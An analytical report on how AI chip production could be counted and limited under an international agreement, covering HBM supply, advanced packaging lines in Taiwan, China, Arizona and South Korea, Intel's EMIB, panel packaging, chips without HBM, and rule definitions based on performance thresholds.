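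In Epoch AI's rougher scenario for 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents if Chinese companies processed two million memory wafers per month and used 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI guessed the 2030 chip's performance because Huawei hasn't published its specifications. The analysis covers Huawei's plans for denser chips through 2031 but doesn't estimate production for that year.

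Epoch AI assumes throughout that HBM remains the binding constraint, and notes that its figures to 2028 become upper limits if packaging or logic runs out first. Its projection does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's view, because its most important input comes from SemiAnalysis.

### Why one-sided monitoring would fail

Governments could estimate how much AI computing power the world is adding to within a few per cent by monitoring TSMC and its partners and adding a rough figure for China. That would not be enough for a limit, because uncounted production in China could keep growing. If an agreement froze Nvidia's output at its 2026 level of 23 million H100-equivalents but did not restrict Chinese production, Huawei would reach between half and four-fifths of that level in Epoch AI's 2030 scenario. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a limit without a count of Chinese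 production.

China would have equally good reasons to refuse a count that covered only Chinese plants. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, and Beijing would want to verify any limit on Nvidia's output. Inspectors acceptable to China would then need access to TSMC's lines in Taiwan and to outside packagers such as ASE and Amkor.

Chinese packagers would also worry that inspections would help Washington choose which suppliers to restrict next, because an inspector who can count packages can probably also see which machines a plant uses. SJ Semiconductor already warns investors that the Entity List could interrupt its supplies.

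### The case against packaging as a means of control

Packaging is a poor place to restrict China without its consent. Asia Times calls China's packaging industry "relatively immune" to US technology blocks because it has a large market share and sophisticated technology. Most of the tools are available, several companies are building capacity at once, and Huawei needs few wafers by TSMC's standards. According to SemiAnalysis, controls on one company achieve little when others can take over the work. JCET and Tongfu, for instance, are building capacity to stack HBM for CXMT.

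Tighter controls on etching and copper-filling tools could slow the expansion. They would also slow HBM production, since HBM stacks need the same kind of etched, copper-filled holes, and that effect would probably matter more. The US government already has stronger means of control in memory and lithography.

### The case for packaging as a place to count

Counting chips requires only a place that they must pass through, so it doesn't matter for this purpose whether China's packaging industry is strong. Logic plants are a worse place to count than packaging plants in China, as they were at TSMC in 2025. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make over a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. Inspectors could easily miss those dies among phone chips.

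Huawei's plans make packaging more important each year. It aims to double performance with each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. If all of it did, the logic in a 970 would cover about 2,700 mm², more than three times the reticle limit, not counting memory. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a similar strategy among Chinese companies generally of making small dies to keep yields reasonable and combining them with advanced packaging.

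Few sites in China do 2.5D packaging so far. If SJ Semiconductor's 85% share has roughly held, its plants in Jiangyin handle most of what Chinese firms buy. JCET's new plant won't open until late 2028. After that the work will spread to more cities and companies, so a count of packaging output would be easier to set up in the next two years than later.

The main weakness of inspecting packaging plants is that a line could go undeclared. A line with a capacity of only 1,000 wafers per month, much smaller than the plants in the table above, could package 192,000 910Cs a year. But it would need 1.9 million HBM stacks, nearly everything SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. Inspectors who also counted memory at CXMT and XMC would notice that many missing stacks. Missing memory would be harder to notice for chips like the 950PR, because CXMT makes large amounts of LPDDR for ordinary products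 and the diverted amount would be a small part of the total.

China wants foreign HBM, which could give it a reason to agree to inspections. A US licence exception already lets Chinese packagers obtain older HBM in return for a count of the stacks. An agreement could extend this arrangement to newer HBM and add inspectors from both sides. But it would also end the shortage that now limits Chinese production, so Washington would be replacing a limit it can enforce alone with one that depends on an accurate count.

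## Packaging lines outside TSMC's Taiwan plants

An agreement that opened China's packaging plants to inspectors would also have to cover every other company that does CoWoS-type work. TSMC's outside packagers alone could have capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month in 2026, according to an Economic Daily News estimate cited by TrendForce. If these lines ran at full capacity for a year, with nine large packages per wafer and a 98% yield, they would produce about 5.8 million packages, roughly the number of chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Shortages of logic dies and memory keep the real figure lower, but inspectors who counted only at TSMC could miss many chips.

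### Lines in operation

The table leaves out Chinese packagers and Intel, which has its own technology.

| Owner and place | Work | Capacity in 2026 (wafers per month) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, six locations in Taiwan | All versions of CoWoS | 120,000–140,000 |
| ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, Taiwan | 2.5D packaging, including CoWoS-S under licence | Part of the outside packagers' 50,000–60,000 |
| Amkor, South Korea | 2.5D packaging | Probably part of the same total |
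| UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker | Interposers for other packagers | Unknown |
| Samsung, South Korea | Its own 2.5D process, I-Cube | Unknown |

The estimate doesn't break down the outside packagers' total by company or country. This matters because SPIL's plants are under the same government as TSMC's, while Amkor's Korean plants are not.

UMC packages few AI chips itself, but its records of interposer deliveries could help inspectors check other packagers. In September 2026 AsiaAI.FYI reported that UMC and Amkor were getting work that TSMC had no room for. A packager that buys its interposers can't start more wafers than it has bought, so inspectors could compare its declared output with UMC's deliveries. This check wouldn't work at TSMC, which makes its own interposers.

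Samsung makes logic dies, HBM and finished packages, so all the records for some products could come from one company. That would make Samsung harder to check, as with Huawei's in-house packaging.

### Lines under construction or planned

| Owner and place | Status in late 2026 | Expected start | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Chiayi, Taiwan (three more plants) | Under construction | Whole site complete by 2031 | No figure |
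| Amkor, Gwangju, South Korea (new building) | Under construction | No date found | No figure |
| Amkor, Arizona, phase 1 | Under construction | Early 2028 | 33,000 m² of cleanroom |
| Amkor, Arizona, phase 2 | Construction to begin in late 2027 | Building complete by end of 2029 | 60,000 m² of cleanroom |
| TSMC, Arizona, first packaging plant | Early construction | CoWoS before 2029 | No figure |
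| TSMC, Arizona, second packaging plant | Planned | No date | No figure |

TSMC also intends to build more packaging plants in Arizona but hasn't said how many. To meet demand for AI packaging, Amkor is expanding a campus in South Korea that it has used since the 1990s, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026).

None of the announcements behind this table gives capacity in wafers per month, and floor area is a poor substitute. Amkor's Arizona campus, for example, will also test chips and add solder bumps to wafers, and the company doesn't say how much of the cleanroom is for 2.5D packaging.

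Even the status of a well-known site can be unclear. TrendForce (2025) reported that the second phase of AP7, TSMC's packaging site in Chiayi, would start production in 2026, a year before the first, because archaeological remains had delayed work on the first. In July, Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026) reported that one plant was in mass production and another was preparing for it. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reported that two were in mass production. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that mass production had begun in June, but also that both plants were still installing equipment and would reach stable volume in 2027.

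Wallstreetcn also reports that equipment makers expect AP7 to start with a different kind of packaging, for Apple, and add CoWoS later. The plant could therefore be in mass production before it packages any AI accelerators.

### What TSMC and Amkor have committed to in Arizona

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and its current plans there list six wafer plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. The latest $100 billion, which it announced in July 2026, is for more wafer and packaging plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts four more plants, for a total of 12. On TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said "four or more" and added that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers.

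In April 2026 Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Nellis and Cherney of Reuters that the company aimed to have CoWoS and its die-stacking technology in Arizona before 2029. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona wafer plant on 4 December. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the company said that early work on its first packaging plant there had started that year, but did not say when the plant would open or which chips it would handle.

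Fitting out a wafer plant can take about two years after the building is finished. TSMC completed the building for its second Arizona plant in 2025 and expects volume production there in the second half of 2027. A packaging plant is simpler to equip, but customers still have to qualify their products on the new line.

TSMC is saving time by putting its first packaging line in an existing building. That also makes satellite images less useful for finding new lines. Analysts can see a new building go up, but they could easily miss a new packaging line inside an existing wafer plant.

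Amkor expects to start production first, in early 2028, at a new campus in Peoria, near TSMC's wafer plants. In September 2026 Amkor announced a second phase almost twice the size of the first, because customers had already committed to more than the first phase could supply. This raised the planned investment to about $12 billion.

In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. The companies will jointly decide which technologies to use, including CoWoS, according to a commentary that Nenni (2026) reproduces in *TSMC and Amkor Technology Announce Long Term Partnership to Accelerate Advanced Packaging*. The announcement gives no volumes, so it doesn't show how much capacity TSMC has promised to use.

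Amkor's Arizona plant is getting more money from customers than from its known federal grant. Nvidia will pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing there, as Stanciuc reports in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (2026). The Commerce Department awarded Amkor up to $407 million in December 2024, when the project was much smaller. A month earlier, the department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its first three Arizona wafer plants, before TSMC had announced any packaging there. Federal tax credits may be worth more than either grant.

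### Where the bonding will happen

Reports differ on how TSMC and Amkor will divide the work. In late 2025, TrendForce relayed reports that TSMC would bond the dies to the interposer wafer in Arizona and Amkor would mount the resulting units on substrates. After the June 2026 agreement, Economic Daily News reported instead that Amkor would do the CoWoS work while TSMC's first plant concentrated on stacking dies.

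Zhang's statement is better evidence of TSMC's own plans than either report, because he is a named executive speaking on the record. But he spoke two months before the agreement with Amkor, and he said some details were still changing. Amkor could do the first CoWoS work in 2028, and TSMC could add its own line later.

How TSMC and Amkor divide the work would determine where inspectors count. Under the first plan, inspectors would count dies and HBM stacks at TSMC, then compare TSMC's deliveries of bonded units with Amkor's receipts. Because each company would keep its own record of the handover, a false count would require them to collude or one to deceive the other. If Amkor did everything from bonding to final test, inspectors would have fewer places to visit but could not make that comparison.

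The agreement makes TSMC a customer of Amkor, so even then TSMC would have records of what it ordered and received. Inspectors could check Amkor's figures against those records, but the records would not cover chips that Amkor packaged directly for Nvidia or anyone else.

### Arizona wafers still go to Taiwan

TSMC has made 4 nm chips in Arizona in high volume since late 2024, and Nvidia is one of the customers. In April 2026 many chips from the plant still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Nellis and Cherney. This had probably not changed by December, since neither Amkor nor TSMC had opened a CoWoS line in Arizona. The 3 nm wafers due from Arizona in 2027 may also have to go abroad for the first few months.

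For now, an AI chip that TSMC makes in Arizona usually crosses at least one border before it is finished. Customs officials therefore have a record of the wafers leaving the United States, and often another of the finished chips or servers coming back. Neither record includes the number of working dies, but an inspector could use both to check a company's figures.

Those records will no longer exist for chips trucked from TSMC's wafer plant to a packager across Phoenix. Without a reporting rule for domestic shipments, outsiders could know less about American production after 2028 than they do today, even though more of the work will be done in the United States.

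### How much packaging will remain in Taiwan

TSMC's Taiwan plants have between 67% and 74% of world capacity in 2026 if the outside packagers have the rest. This estimate leaves out Samsung, Intel and the Chinese packagers, so the true share is somewhat lower. Taiwan's total share is higher than TSMC's because SPIL and ASE also have lines there. If half of the outside capacity were in Taiwan, its total would be about 85%.

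The future share depends mostly on companies other than TSMC. TSMC reportedly plans to have capacity for 260,000 wafers per month by 2028. Little of that capacity can be in Arizona if TSMC opens its line there shortly before 2029, so the 2028 rows below count all of it as Taiwanese.

| Scenario | TSMC in Taiwan (wafers per month) | All other lines counted | TSMC-in-Taiwan share |
|---|---|---|---|
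| 2026, low TSMC estimate and high outside estimate | 120,000 | 60,000 | 67% |
| 2026, high TSMC estimate and low outside estimate | 140,000 | 50,000 | 74% |
| 2028, outside packagers stay at 55,000 | 260,000 | 55,000 | 83% |
| 2028, outside packagers double to 110,000 | 260,000 | 110,000 | 70% |
| After 2030, with 30% of TSMC's packaging in Arizona | 182,000 | 188,000 | 49% |

The last row is a hypothetical in which TSMC moves about 30% of its packaging to Arizona, its total stays at 260,000, and the outside packagers' capacity stays at 110,000. The 30% is the share of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below that will be in Arizona once the announced plants are complete, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC has not committed to moving that share of its packaging.

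Taiwan's plants will therefore probably still dominate in 2028, and their share could rise despite construction elsewhere. TSMC also plans to put about 70% of its new wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan. According to 张, Wei said in October that the company would build 13 there and five or six abroad over the next few years.

### More sites, but few new owners

New lines in Arizona and South Korea would add only slightly to an inspectorate's work. Amkor and TSMC, which own the new lines in the table, already do this kind of packaging, so inspectors would deal with familiar companies and similar records. TSMC is evaluating Texas as another location. It is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip project, but Wei said TSMC would have to run any such plant itself.

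Tracking parts between sites is harder than checking a single plant, where an inspector can compare a day's inputs with its outputs. With wafer plants in Taiwan, Arizona and later Japan, and packagers in at least three places, a logic die could take many routes. Inspectors would have to match each shipment with a receipt, and some dies would always be in transit. A company could also try to hide a shortage during an inspection by counting the same dies twice, once at the site that shipped them and once at the site that received them. Inspecting both sites on the same day would make that difficult.

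Inspectors' legal access would differ from place to place. The United States already lets international inspectors into private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the 1998 law implementing the treaty requires a warrant if the owner refuses consent and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Congress gave the president the same power over chip plant inspections, China would have reason to doubt that the Arizona lines were open to inspection.

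Spreading packaging lines across several countries would make the count of AI chips less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. A blockade or invasion could stop most of the world's advanced packaging and keep inspectors out. Governments would then have no reliable figures from Taiwan just when each side had the strongest reason to stockpile chips. Lines in Arizona and South Korea could keep working, and inspectors there could keep counting.

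### Taiwan's place in an agreement

Taiwan has most of the packaging lines but could not easily sign an agreement about them. China claims the island as its territory, and the United States does not officially recognise Taiwan as a state. China would almost certainly reject a treaty that listed Taiwan as an equal party. Taiwan would be just as likely to reject one in which China consented to inspections on Taiwan's behalf.

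One way around this would be for Taiwan to accept inspections under a separate agreement with Washington. The two sides could sign it through the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, which handle relations in place of embassies, as they did with their January 2026 trade and investment deal.

Nuclear inspections offer a closer precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped recognising the government in Taipei in 1971 but has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. So an international body can do technical inspections in Taiwan without settling whether it is a state. But a packaging plant is more commercially sensitive than a power reactor. China would also want its own experts to take part before it trusted the results, and Taiwan would probably refuse to admit inspectors from mainland China.

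Taiwan's secrecy laws would be another obstacle. In late 2023 its government put wafer-level packaging, along with its special materials and equipment, on a list of "national core key technologies". Under the National Security Act, people who steal trade secrets in these fields for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 12 years. The law targets theft and unauthorised use, so TSMC can still choose to share CoWoS with Amkor. It is less clear whether inspectors could legally take notes on TSMC's process, so Taiwan would probably need to define what they could record. Counts of wafers, dies and stacks would reveal much less than the settings of a bonding machine.

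The government also controls large investments abroad. In July 2026, Taiwan's Department of Investment Review approved a $20 billion payment by TSMC to its Arizona subsidiary for a wafer plant and a packaging plant (Han, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, 2026). That is less than a tenth of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona, so the government will presumably be able to delay later payments or attach conditions to them. So far, it has allowed packaging to move abroad. Refusing now would be difficult because the trade deal with Washington provides for $250 billion of direct investment in the United States by Taiwanese companies.

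In June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted entities, so Taiwanese exporters need a licence to supply them. This requirement would apply to packaging equipment and know-how as well as chips. It is less effective against front companies, as the Sophgo case showed for US controls.

### Would American lines help an agreement or make it easier to leave?

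One argument that packaging lines in the United States would help monitor and limit AI chip production is that the US government would have direct authority over them. Washington can already regulate TSMC's Taiwan plants indirectly, but it can't send officials into a plant in Chiayi without Taiwan's permission. In Arizona, Congress could require packagers to install meters, report their output and admit inspectors.

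American packaging lines would also give the United States something to offer China in exchange for inspections. China would be unlikely to open SJ Semiconductor's plants to inspectors in return for a promise about factories in Taiwan, which it regards as Chinese territory. Inspections in Arizona would be a more equal exchange. They could start with a trial at Amkor's plant, where the company could install counting equipment before production begins in 2028.

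The opposite argument is that a country with its own wafers, packaging and memory can leave an agreement and keep producing. Today the United States would need Taiwan's cooperation to package most of its AI chips. Taiwan, or other countries with influence over it, could use that dependence to press the United States to stay in the agreement. The City of Phoenix describes the planned plants as an "independent" manufacturing cluster. That independence may be good for American supply, but it would weaken the pressure to stay.

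Even a fairly small packaging line could make a significant number of AI chips. A line that processes 10,000 wafers per month, with nine packages per wafer and a 98% yield, could make about 1.06 million large accelerators a year. If an agreement let a party leave with three months' notice, as many arms control treaties do, that line could make about 265,000 accelerators during the notice period.

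But a complete supply chain also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and substrates. A million accelerators with eight HBM stacks each would need more than eight million stacks. Two of the three main HBM suppliers are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American but makes most of its memory in Asia. According to the commentary on the Amkor agreement, the new American lines will probably benefit Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, which suggests that Arizona's packagers will keep importing substrates.

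The timing also weakens the argument about leaving, at least for this decade. Amkor's first phase opens in 2028, its second phase won't be complete until late 2029, and TSMC expects 2 nm production in Arizona only by the end of the decade. Until then, the United States would lose most of its supply of finished AI chips if it lost access to Asian plants. Before 2030, American lines would therefore probably help an agreement more than they hurt it. After that, their effect will depend increasingly on whether memory makers have also moved HBM production to the United States.

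Taiwan's interests differ from those of both large powers. Many Taiwanese see the world's dependence on TSMC as protection against an attack, and each packaging line that opens abroad slightly reduces that dependence. An agreement that froze packaging capacity at existing levels would preserve Taiwan's share, while one that let only Arizona expand would reduce it. Taiwan's government might cooperate readily with a freeze but slowly with an agreement that favored Arizona, and inspectors would need its cooperation at most of the important plants.

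## Intel's EMIB, panel packaging and chips that avoid 2.5D packaging

A freeze on packaging capacity would need to define which kinds of packaging it covers, because a rule that named only CoWoS would soon miss some of the largest AI chips. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report in July that Google had chosen Intel's EMIB-T process over CoWoS-L for a future TPU codenamed Humufish. TSMC is also preparing a successor to CoWoS that uses panels instead of wafers, and some AI chips don't need 2.5D packaging.

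### How EMIB works

EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) uses small silicon bridges only where two dies meet, whereas CoWoS places an interposer under all the dies. The manufacturer sets each bridge into a cavity in the substrate and builds more layers of wiring over it, as Patel described in 2022. Intel then attaches the logic dies and HBM directly to the substrate. EMIB-T, the newest version, adds vertical connections through the bridges so that power can reach the chips from below.

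EMIB's main attraction is its lower cost, since its small bridges waste less of a wafer than large interposers do. Large CoWoS packages use about 60% of the silicon and EMIB about 90%, according to *Coraz więcej klientów interesuje się technologią EMIB* (Wedelek, 2026), a Polish digest of a Tom's Hardware report. The broker Bernstein estimates that packaging a chip like Nvidia's Rubin costs a few hundred dollars with EMIB and $900 to $1,000 with CoWoS.

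Intel is now making the first batches of an EMIB-T package about 120 mm on each side, with around 20 bridges. According to 권's *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (2026), Intel describes the package as nine reticles in size and says nobody else has started producing one that large. TSMC's C.C. Wei had said in October that he thought only TSMC could mass-produce packages of five reticles. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) points out that Intel adds up the area of the compute and memory silicon, while TSMC measures the interposer underneath. An interposer would have to be somewhat larger than nine reticles to hold the same silicon side by side.

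EMIB has no interposer wafers to count. If each bridge measured 25 mm², one wafer would yield about 2,500 bridges, enough for 125 packages with 20 bridges each. The same wafer holds only five square interposers, each nine reticles in area. A limit on wafers per month would therefore hardly restrict EMIB.

Inspectors could still count logic dies, HBM stacks and finished packages, because Intel has to join the dies and stacks to make each package. The EMIB bridges are less useful for checking those counts because, as Patel noted, ordinary substrate makers can embed them too, so a supplier in another country might hold the records.

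### Intel's plants and customers

Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico and in Penang, Malaysia. 권 reports that the building for Intel's advanced packaging plant in Penang is 99% complete and that Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation there over two years from 2027. Intel doesn't appear to have published its EMIB capacity. Inspecting the Penang site under an agreement would require Malaysia's consent.

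Intel has shipped over 150 million products that use an earlier version of EMIB or Foveros, its process for stacking dies. Many of these are ordinary PC and server processors, so inspectors would have to pick out AI chips from a much larger volume of products than at TSMC's CoWoS lines.

EMIB-T's first customer, which Intel hasn't named, has finished its design, and Intel plans volume production in 2027. Intel says substrate yield is above its year-end target, but hasn't published that target. Substrates this large can warp when heated, which misaligns the contacts. In 2022, Patel put EMIB's yield near 100%, but for smaller packages.

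The companies linked to Intel's packaging in 2026 include:

- **Microsoft.** In November it agreed to use EMIB for its own Azure chips. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology* identifies the version as EMIB-T, but GeekRadar says the agreement leaves both the package and the chip unspecified.
- **Amazon Web Services and Cisco.** Intel names both as customers for its advanced packaging. This does not show that Amazon will use it for its Trainium accelerators.
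- **Google.** Besides the report about Humufish, Wedelek relays one that Google has ordered more than three million TPUs for 2028.
- **Nvidia.** It is reportedly studying whether Intel could join up to four dies in its future Feynman chips.

Google's reported order is the most important of these for an agreement. Packaging three million TPUs with CoWoS would take about 28,000 wafers per month, or 11% of the capacity TSMC reportedly plans for 2028, if nine such packages fitted on a wafer and 98% worked. Inspectors who visited only CoWoS lines would miss all of these TPUs. But if TSMC made the logic dies, its shipping records would show the dies leaving for Intel.

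### TSMC's response

Two weeks after Wei welcomed competition from EMIB in July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly develops EMIB-like packaging to counter Intel* that TSMC was working on its own version of EMIB. If that succeeds, a rule that names only CoWoS could miss AI chips packaged in TSMC's own plants.

张 reports that TSMC is also developing a nine-reticle version of CoWoS. When an analyst asked in October whether TSMC would take over if a competitor failed to deliver, Wei did not answer directly, but said getting customers' products to market was the priority. So a customer could move a chip from CoWoS to EMIB and back, and a rule should treat the chip the same way with either packaging.

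### Panels instead of wafers

CoPoS, or Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate, is TSMC's planned way to package chips on rectangular glass panels instead of round wafers. Wei says the aim is to control future costs.

By June 2026, suppliers had installed the first demonstration tools at VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary, according to Chen's *Global suppliers race accelerates* (2026). TrendForce expects pilot production on 310 by 310 mm panels in 2027, according to TechNews' *台積電加速布局 CoPoS，台灣面板廠及相關材料、設備商藉 FOPLP 卡位玻璃基板先機* (2026).

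Forecasts of when TSMC will mass-produce panel packages differ. A Korean newspaper reported that production could start as early as 2027, but people in Taiwan's industry thought that was too soon, according to TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026). DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) describes commercialization as unlikely before 2030. The later date is more plausible because TSMC was still testing tools in mid-2026. TSMC says that panels will not soon replace CoWoS for the largest AI processors, according to Shilov's *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026).

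Wafers per month is a misleading measure of panel packaging capacity, because panels and wafers hold different numbers of packages. The table shows how many square packages fit on a 300 mm wafer, on TSMC's planned panel and on a larger panel size common in the substrate industry, assuming that a 3 mm rim is unusable.

| Interposer size | 300 mm wafer | 310 × 310 mm panel | 510 × 515 mm panel |
|---|---|---|---|
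| 3.3 reticles | 16 | 25 | 81 |
| 5.5 reticles | 9 | 16 | 49 |
| 14 reticles | 2 | 4 | 16 |

TSMC's panel has 36% more area than a wafer but holds twice as many of the largest packages. If an agreement limited a line to 10,000 wafers per month and counted each panel as one wafer, the operator could make 56% to 100% more packages by switching to these panels. With the larger panels, it could make five to eight times as many.

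Converting wafers and panels into square metres would help compare them, but only roughly, because panels waste less of their area at the edges. Counting finished packages and their contents works for both.

### Stacked dies

SoIC, TSMC's die-stacking process, creates a different problem for inspectors because a finished stack can go through CoWoS as if it were a single die.

AMD's MI300X, an accelerator from 2023, has eight compute dies stacked on four base dies. These 12 dies reach the interposer as four stacks, alongside eight HBM stacks. An inspector who counted each stack as one die would record four logic dies instead of 12. Inspectors would also need records from the stacking line to reconcile the packaging line's figures with those of the wafer plant.

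Future designs could put memory directly on top of the logic, with no interposer or bridges between them. A rule that covered only side-by-side dies would miss these chips, even though they could be more powerful than today's.

### AI chips without HBM

Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor from almost a whole wafer. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, measures 46,225 mm², about 57 times the area of the H100's logic die. The wafer stays in one piece, so the links between its parts are already in the silicon. Its 44 GB of memory is also in the silicon, which lets it generate answers very quickly.

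Cerebras had revenue of about $510 million in 2025, compared with about $194 billion for Nvidia's data centre business in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. But in the same month OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing through 2028, for over $10 billion. At roughly 25 kilowatts per system, that would require at most 30,000 wafers. They would contain as much silicon as 1.7 million H100 dies, although area is only a rough guide to computing power. A count at packaging lines would miss all of these chips, but TSMC could count them easily because each wafer becomes one processor.

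Groq, another American company, also keeps a model's data in memory on the chip, but uses many ordinary-sized dies. Its first chip had 230 MB, so a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each needed at least 305 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a newer version of the chip. Each rack holds 256 of them, with 128 GB of on-chip memory in total, less than the HBM in one B200. Nvidia intends the racks to work alongside its Rubin GPUs, so customers would still buy chips with HBM. Nvidia does not appear to have published sales figures for the new chip.

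Graphics cards are the most common AI-capable chips without HBM. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of graphics memory, which sits on the circuit board around the processor and needs no 2.5D packaging. Nvidia's gaming business made about $16 billion in revenue in the same fiscal year, but most of its products are less powerful than the 5090, and most buyers use them for games. These cards run small and medium-sized models well and cost much less than data centre chips.

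All three designs have drawbacks for training large models. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. A model with a trillion parameters then needs 16 TB, before counting intermediate results:

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chips needed to hold 16 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB of HBM | 8 TB/s | 84 |
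| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB of graphics memory | 1.8 TB/s | 500 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB on the wafer | 21,000 TB/s | 364 |
| Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB on the chip | 80 TB/s | About 70,000 |

Cerebras gets around the limit by keeping the parameters in a separate memory system and sending them to the wafer layer by layer. It has trained models with tens of billions of parameters this way, but no leading laboratory appears to have trained its main model on its chips.

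Graphics cards also have slow links to other chips. The RTX 5090 exchanges data with them at about 0.13 TB/s, compared with 1.8 TB/s for the B200. Training a large model requires constant exchanges between chips, so 500 RTX 5090s would spend much of their time waiting for data.

Groq designed its chips to run models rather than train them. That is a weaker reason to leave them out of an agreement on AI computing than it once was, because running models now takes a large share of the world's AI chips. A country could also use chips without HBM to answer users' questions and keep its HBM chips for training.

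### How the alternatives compare

The table also includes Huawei's 950PR. If it does lack HBM, it is the largest known example of such a data centre accelerator by production volume, based on Epoch AI's estimate.

| Technology | Passes through a 2.5D line? | Uses HBM? | Scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | Yes | Yes, for AI accelerators | 120,000–140,000 wafers per month at TSMC |
| Intel's EMIB-T | Yes, but without an interposer | Yes | First batches; volume production due in 2027 |
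| TSMC's CoPoS | Yes, on panels | Yes, for AI accelerators | Tool testing; no volume production |
| SoIC combined with CoWoS | Yes, after stacking | Yes | In volume production for AMD |
| Huawei's 950PR | Probably | Probably not | About 750,000 chips |
| Cerebras's wafer-scale chip | No | No | Small but growing; revenue of $510 million in 2025 |
| Groq's chips | No | No | No published volume |
| Graphics cards | No | No | Large, but mostly for games |

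Chips without HBM are still a small part of the computing power in AI data centres. The 950PR's estimated output is equivalent to about 380,000 H100s, less than 2% of Nvidia's 23 million. But these figures reflect a market where only supply limits how many chips with HBM companies can buy. If an agreement capped only those chips, buyers would have a strong reason to buy chips without HBM, and designers would have a reason to improve them.

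### Which definition would last

Defining a rule by the names of packaging processes is the weakest approach. A rule that covered only CoWoS would miss Google's TPUs if their packaging moved to Intel. Governments could add Intel's EMIB and Foveros, but the rule would then cover millions of PC processors. Companies also introduce new processes every few years and could easily rename old ones.

A rule could instead cover any package that joins logic to HBM. This would include CoWoS, EMIB and CoPoS, and inspectors could apply it at the bonding step without knowing how fast the chip is. The rule would have to include memory stacked on top of the logic. It would also have to define HBM by what it does, or a manufacturer could change the design slightly and sell it under another name. BIS's limit on bandwidth per square millimetre is a useful model for that definition. Even if well worded, the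 rule would miss the 950PR, Cerebras and Groq chips, and graphics cards.

A definition based on the finished chip's performance would cover all four chips. BIS's main threshold is a performance score of 4,800. Based on the companies' published specifications, Groq's first chip scores 6,000, the RTX 5090 about 6,700 and the 950PR about 8,000. The WSE-3 is far above the threshold.

A performance threshold has gaps as well. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a performance score of only about 2,400, but gave it HBM with 4 TB/s of bandwidth, more than the H100's. This made it good at running models, and in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export it because of its memory and connections. The threshold would also miss the weak processors that smugglers reportedly use to carry HBM into China.

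Designers can also aim just below a threshold. Nvidia's RTX 5090D, a version for China, scores about 4,750. With a threshold of 4,800, two of these chips would go uncounted, even though together they have more computing power than one chip at the threshold. Adding up the performance of every data centre chip, including those below the threshold, would reduce the incentive to design chips this way.

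The other difficulty is verifying a chip's performance. An inspector can see HBM stacks on a packaging line, but would need the chip's design or a test of the finished chip to determine its performance. The same problem led BIS to count transistors.

If governments could choose only one definition, performance would work best, because they want to limit computing power and designers can change the packaging or memory without giving it up. A better rule would cover any chip that exceeded the performance threshold or contained HBM. The HBM condition would cover the H20 and the smugglers' packages, and the performance condition would cover accelerators built without HBM.

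Such a rule would also cover the most powerful gaming cards. Governments could exempt cards sold to consumers, but some buyers would put them in data centres anyway. If governments counted the cards without capping them, they could at least see whether sales were growing faster than demand from gamers could explain.

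## How a packaging line could be metered under an agreement

Inspectors could count packages in Taiwan, China and Arizona only if an agreement gave them access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt work towards superintelligence. The paper defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

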